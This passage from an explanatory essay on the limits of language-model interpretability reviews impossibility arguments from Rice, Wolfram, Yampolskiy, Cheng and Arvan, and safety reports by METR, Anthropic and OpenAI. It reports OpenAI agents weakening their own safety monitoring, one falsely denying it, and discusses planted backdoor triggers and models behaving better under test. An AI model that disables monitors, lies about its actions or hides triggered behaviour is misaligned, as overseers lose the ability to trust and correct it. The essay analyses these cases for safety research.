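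METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

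The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, although METR says Anthropic made no redactions. The conclusion is therefore more credible than a company's own assurance, but it doesn't come from an independent examination of the models. It also may not apply to later models. If a model is safe only because it is too weak to do serious damage, a stronger successor with the same character may not be safe.

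OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents had just gone too far in trying to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

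OpenAI has complete access to its own models, so secrecy cannot be why the October cases are unexplained. But emergent misalignment also had no accepted explanation when researchers first reported it, so these cases may yet be explained.

### How much understanding would reliance need?

The number of tests needed depends on how much harm a failure does and how often people use the model. If an application will run *N* times and its owners can tolerate *m* failures, they need to show that the failure rate is below *m*/*N*, which by the rule above takes about 3*N*/*m* tests without a failure. A recipe assistant with a million uses a year and a tolerance of 300 bad answers needs 10,000 clean tests, which is easy. An agent that will take a billion actions, any one of which could cause a disaster, would need 3 billion.

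Behavioural testing is enough for the recipe assistant, even without knowing how the model works, but no realistic testing programme is enough for the agent. The agent's developers would need either an explanation that shows which situations cause the failure, so that they could test those, or a proof that the failure cannot happen. The toxic persona feature is a small example of such an explanation, because it was a better guide to the outcome of training than the model's answers were.

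Developers can also rely on safeguards outside the model, such as denying it access to dangerous tools or having a separate program monitor its actions. If an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, one task in a million leads to harm. This calculation is wrong if the monitor is more likely to fail when the agent misbehaves, as in OpenAI's October cases, where the misbehaviour consisted of weakening the monitor.

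## Are there proofs that language models cannot be understood?

Experiments have explained some of what language models do, but much remains unexplained. Some people think this will always be so, and a few offer what they consider a proof. If one of these proofs is correct, better tools and more patience will not help. Most of the arguments start from sound mathematics or logic, so we usually need to check whether it applies to language models in the way the argument claims.

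### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the word "attack", rather than how its code is written. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

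The theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no single program can determine whether any given program will ever finish running. Suppose a program, the checker, could do this. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes another program's text as input and uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish if given its own text. If it would finish, the contrary program runs forever, and if it wouldn't, the contrary program stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would finish if and only if it didn't finish, so the checker cannot exist.

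Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that print "attack". To find out whether some program P finishes, they could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if P finishes, so the detector would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

Unlike the programs in these proofs, a language model always finishes, because it accepts a limited amount of text and does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. The proofs therefore don't rule out knowing whether a model will ever write something harmful. For example, if a model accepts at most 1,000 tokens, trying every possible input would settle whether it ever ranks "attack" as the most likely next token.

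A computer could in principle answer the question with that procedure, but in practice there are far too many inputs to test. With 50,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 places, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁰.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if a model runs in a loop with unlimited external memory, because such a system could carry out any computation. The theorem still doesn't make models unknowable. Real memory is always limited and, more importantly, the theorem only rules out a method that works for *every* program. People can still understand particular programs.

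For example, a short program could search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. For decades after Turing's proof, nobody knew whether this program would ever stop. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that it won't. Programmers also prove things about useful software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They had designed its roughly 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind.

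A proof can cover every input, even when there are infinitely many, without testing any of them. Suppose a neuron takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each be any number from 0 to 1. It computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The output is largest when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, so it never exceeds 3.

Proofs of this kind get harder in large networks because the neurons depend on one another. If two neurons always have the same activation, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if we track only each neuron's range, we can conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, such errors build up until the calculated range is too wide to be useful. Tracking the dependencies between neurons gives narrower ranges but takes far more computation. There is also no precise definition of "harmful"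 to use in a proof. These are serious obstacles to proving a language model safe, but they don't follow from Rice's theorem.

### Computation without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a different reason for pessimism. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argued that trained networks rely on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result faster than by working through its steps. Doubling a number 100 times is reducible, because we can multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰ instead.

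Wolfram based his argument on very simple systems that he could draw in full. One was a grid of black and white cells in which each row develops from the row above. The computer applies one of two fixed rules at each place in the grid. Wolfram wanted a pattern that would start from a single black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. He had the computer switch the rule at one random place at a time and keep any change that didn't make the result worse.

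The search succeeded, and different runs found different solutions. A person can solve the problem by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but the random search usually missed that simple solution. Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in most of the solutions the search found. He got similar results when he trained such grids to compute a mathematical function.

Wolfram concludes that training finds some complicated process that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism piece by piece. Someone might similarly build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall's pattern would have no explanation except that those stones were there. He therefore expects no general account of how a trained network works that a person could follow. He also thinks that people can guarantee in advance what a system will do only if it is reducible, but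 that a reducible system can't use the full power of computation.

Wolfram's experiments show that a search can find a complicated solution when a simple one exists. But he judged most of the solutions by looking at pictures of them, and a process can look complicated to someone who doesn't know how to describe it. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained a network to add on a clock face, and saw no clear pattern in its 200,000 parameters until they described them with sines and cosines. Their training also penalised large parameters, which favours simpler solutions, whereas Wolfram's search did not favour them. Wolfram says we can expect the processes he found to be irreducible, but he does not prove that they are.

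Also, irreducibility would rule out only a shortcut to a language model's exact output. Anyone who wanted that output would have to do about as much arithmetic as the model does, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a single prompt. People want to know other things, such as what the model does with prompts of a certain kind, and these questions can have simple answers even if there is no shortcut to the exact output.

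Wolfram writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can describe without following every step. His example is the gas laws, which hold even though the motion of the molecules is too complicated to follow. He accepts that large networks already show such regularities in their training curves, which are the basis of scaling laws, but he doubts whether the regularities will concern anything we care about.

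Experiments can address that question, and some of the results are encouraging. OpenAI's researchers found a regularity inside a model, a feature they called the toxic persona, that bears directly on whether the model is malicious. There is also some evidence for Wolfram's trade-off, since the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained to be readable were worse at predicting text. But larger sparse models reduced that disadvantage, so engineers can improve the trade-off, and it does not prove that language models cannot be understood.

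### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Computer scientists have more exact results about how hard networks are to explain. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treated the search for circuits as a set of mathematical problems and worked out how hard each one is. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks of the kind that form the feed-forward blocks of language models.

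One of their problems is to find a small circuit that still gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input when all the other neurons are deleted. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but finding one is hard. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

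If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that no input exists on which the two differ. Some problems turned out to be easy, however:

| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a set of at most *u* neurons that reproduces the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find such a set that works for every input | Complete for a class believed to be harder than NP |
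| Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, and one neuron it cannot do without | Quick |
| Find neurons that are strongly active on every example of one kind and on none of another | Quick |

The problems remain hard even when the search is restricted to shallow networks. No quick method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size either, unless the field's usual assumptions are wrong.

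The fourth problem in the table can be solved quickly. Suppose a researcher lists the neurons in any order and deletes them one by one. The full network gives the right output and, usually, a network with no neurons left does not, so some deletion must change the output from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that deletion form a circuit that works but breaks without the next neuron on the list. With 1,000 neurons, the researcher can find such a deletion in about 10 runs by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The circuit may contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need, but it is still useful because the researcher knows one place where an intervention will break it.

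Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why existing tools have mixed results. A popular automated method removes components one at a time, as long as the model's behaviour hardly changes. Because it runs quickly, it is probably not solving the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding the easier kind of circuit. Such a circuit can match the model on the researchers' examples but fail on other inputs.

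These results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest networks that could exist. A problem can be very hard in the worst case but manageable in the cases people meet in practice. For example, nobody knows a quick general method for finding the shortest route through a list of cities, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Trained networks might similarly have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They add that researchers can convert some of the NP-complete problems into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists.

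Their results are a good reason not to expect a program that takes any network and returns its smallest circuit. But researchers seldom need the smallest one, and as the XOR experiments showed, many circuits may work equally well. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that explaining cognition from its underlying circuits is also computationally hard, and that even approximate answers are hard to find. Neuroscientists have still learned a great deal about brains, partly by asking easier questions.

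### Accurate or comprehensible?

In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy argues for two claims, which he calls unexplainability and incomprehensibility. The first is that for certain decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He supports these claims with a result about compression, a theorem of logic and a comparison between human and machine intelligence.

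The compression argument relies on the fact that no method can shorten every string of a given length and still allow each one to be recovered. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. Yampolskiy treats an explanation as a shortened version of the model and its data that loses nothing relevant, and concludes that some decisions have no such explanation.

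The count is correct, but it doesn't show which strings can't be shortened. A million digits of π look random, yet a short program can print them all. Gradient descent shaped a trained network to predict text that is full of regularities, so the network isn't a random string. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to contain the whole model. To explain why Haiku answered "Austin", researchers needed the steps through Texas, not Haiku's knowledge of unrelated subjects.

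The argument from logic uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions to mathematical conjectures and their explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping may not preserve what the decisions are about.

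That concession is significant. Gödel's statements concern all of the infinitely many natural numbers, while "This model gives 'Paris' as the most likely next token for this prompt" concerns one finite calculation, and the record of that calculation proves it. The proof is unhelpful because it is billions of multiplications long, but Gödel's theorem has nothing to do with length. Explaining why a program made a decision is also different from proving that the decision was right. Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation is a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would justify the move even if the program had chosen it for some other reason.

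Yampolskiy's comparison of minds doesn't depend on either theorem. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he imagines a machine that can hold a trillion. Some of its reasons might involve too many considerations at once for anyone to follow. Chess already provides examples. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and some wins take more than 500 moves. Each move is provably right, but even strong players can make little sense of most of them.

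People get around the limits of short-term memory by writing things down, dividing the work and inventing concepts that stand for many details. Engineers design airliners this way, although none of them can hold the whole design in mind. Some explanations might still be too complex for people to understand even with these methods. But Yampolskiy is writing about a future superintelligence, and his argument can't show whether this is already true of today's language models.

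Yampolskiy's most useful point is his general rule that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is. This is often true when someone adds detail, as in his mortgage example, but not when someone finds better concepts. Kepler replaced earlier astronomers' systems of circles with a single ellipse for each planet, which was both simpler and more accurate. Similarly, an account of Nanda's network in terms of rotations is much shorter than a list of its parameters and far better than saying only that it has learned some arithmetic. Nobody can know in advance how many such improvements remain to be found in large models.

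### Would a readable model be an expert system?

In March 2026 Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University offered a proof by contradiction. According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, whatever people can explain about a language model is the part they could have had without it. The comparison is with expert systems, which were the dominant approach to AI in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote down what they knew as rules of the form "if this, then that". The argument runs as follows:

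1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. Human-readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

The argument uses "expert system" to mean different things in steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, however large and whoever wrote it. But the evidence for step 4 comes from systems that people built with rules they wrote by hand. The failure of those systems shows that programmers couldn't write good enough rules from interviews, but it doesn't show that no such rules exist.

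A network of neurons that replace negative sums with zero can be written as a list of rules. Each neuron passes on its sum if the sum is above zero, and otherwise passes on zero. The list could have an entry for every combination of these two cases across the network, so 40 neurons could produce up to 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. Yampolskiy similarly writes that people could convert any AI into a large tree of "if" statements, which would be readable but not understandable.

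If Cheng allows the rules to be as long as necessary, then some sets of rules are as capable as a language model, and step 4 is false. If the rules must be short enough for a person to take in, then the argument shows at most that no short list of rules describes everything a model does. Few people would dispute that, and Lillicrap and Kording had already suggested the same about trained networks in general.

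Cheng's argument would also prove something false about ordinary software. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which no set of rules drawn from interviews with grandmasters had ever done. People wrote Deep Blue's program, and its strength came from applying their rules to enormous numbers of positions. Yet Cheng's argument implies that no readable rules could describe it.

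Cheng's stronger argument cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. This helps explain why interviews with experts produced such poor rules. It also applies to language models, since Haiku described the school method of addition when it had used a different one. But researchers found the method it had used by looking inside the model. Polanyi's point is about what people can report about their own skills, and an outside observer may be able to discover more.

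Cheng also argues that AI cannot help us understand language models. Cheng claims that a model cannot explain itself because Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. This misstates the theorem, which limits what a system can prove. Gödel's proof depends on arithmetic being able to describe its own formulas and proofs, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code.

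If a larger AI explains a smaller one, Cheng continues, someone must explain the larger one, and so on without end. But we can test an explanation without understanding whoever gave it. When AI agents described the neurons of a Qwen model, Goodfire's researchers checked the descriptions against the neurons' activations and didn't need to know how the agents had come up with the descriptions.

Even if the contradiction held, it would show only that the rules do not capture everything a model does. It would not support the claim in Cheng's title that the part they miss is the valuable one. Cheng still recommends using interpretability to reduce the most dangerous blind spots and to understand local causes, instead of seeking a complete explanation. Most researchers in the field could accept that advice without accepting the proof.

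### The rule that changes at midnight

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no research can reliably establish, before a model misbehaves, what it has learned. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025, is a popular account of Arvan's longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned the rule "tell humans the truth", or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that moment fits both rules equally well. That date has passed, but the argument works with any later date, so there are infinitely many such rules.

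The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle about evidence in general. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both the prediction that the next emerald will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

If this made knowledge of language models impossible, it would make knowledge impossible in every other science too. Our observations so far fit the hypotheses that gravity will reverse next week and that aspirin will become a poison. The argument would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. Arvan thinks that we can control AI only as we control people, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour. But our evidence that those methods work is also a finite set of observations, and it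 fits the hypothesis that they will stop working tomorrow.

Scientists deal with the puzzle partly by preferring simpler explanations. In *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on LessWrong, someone who shares Arvan's worry accepts that this preference is safe enough for gravity but thinks it is not safe for language models, because training can have complicated and unintended effects on how a model behaves when conditions change.

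This reply is partly right. Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. A planted trigger could be almost impossible to find by testing alone. If it were a password of 20 random letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ passwords to try. But these findings about models are specific reasons to suspect hidden rules, and the number of rules we can imagine gives us no further reason.

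Infinitely many alternatives can also have a low total probability. Suppose we give the first of Arvan's time-limited rules a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125%, and so on. The probabilities add up to only 1%, even though the list never ends. Whether 1% is a sensible figure for a given model depends on how developers trained it and what researchers have found inside it.

Language models also differ from emeralds in ways that help researchers. A model with fixed parameters has no clock, so its output depends only on those parameters, the input and the program's random choices. It can behave differently in 2030 only if something in its input indicates the date, and researchers can put that date in a prompt today. They can also look for the part of the network that responds to dates and switch it off, whereas they cannot inspect the law of gravity for an exception.

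The number of possible prompts is finite for a model that accepts a limited amount of text, not uncountably large, as Arvan describes it. The figure of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ is still large enough to support a more modest version of the argument, that testing alone cannot establish how a model will behave in circumstances unlike any in the tests. Arvan points out that no model has ever had power over humanity, and a simulation of that situation may differ from the real thing in ways the model can detect. This is a good reason to be careful about giving models such power.

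### Bengio's doubt

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is pessimistic about understanding them but does not claim to have a proof. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, quotes his October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Bengio said he did not believe that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they might get some interesting clues. He hoped instead for AI that reaches its answers through a process people can divide into interpretable parts.

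Bengio does not specify the fundamental reasons in the quoted remark, so we can't test them as we can test the steps of Cheng's argument. His remark is a forecast, and his experience gives it some weight, but other experts disagree. Xataka contrasts his view with Cammarata's claim two years later that networks are much easier to understand than people had thought. The clues have certainly become more substantial since 2024, as researchers have traced Haiku's route from Dallas to Austin and published the larger neuron studies of 2026.

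Under Bengio's alternative, an engineer could design a system that passes readable intermediate results from one part to another, and check each result without having to understand every neuron. The readable steps would have to be the ones that actually produce the answer, unlike the steps in Haiku's account of how it added.

### Complete, exact and universal

Some limits do survive these objections. They apply to understanding that is universal, exact or complete.

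Universal understanding would mean having one method that answers every question about every system. Rice's theorem rules this out for programs in general. For networks, the results on circuits make it very unlikely that any quick method will find the smallest circuit in every case.

An exact account of a model would reproduce everything it does, down to the last digit of every probability. Such an account can't be shorter than the shortest program that gives exactly the same outputs, so any shorter description must be wrong about at least one input. Cheng cites a similar theorem, that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail somewhere. Nobody knows how long the shortest program is for a large language model. It can't be much longer than the model's own code and parameters, and it might be considerably shorter. But if it is still billions of characters long, no exact account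 will fit in a book.

A large model is essentially opaque to people on the strictest reading of Humphreys's definition, because a complete account would cover every input and every step, which is more than any person could survey.

Developers who want a guarantee about a model's behaviour need a narrower kind of completeness. To prove that a model will never reveal a certain password, they would have to cover every possible input, but they could ignore almost everything else about the model. Their bounds could be loose as long as they ruled out that one answer. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, but none of the theorems shows that it is impossible for a particular model. Developers could make the proof easier by designing the model with it in mind, as the programmers of seL4 did with their code.
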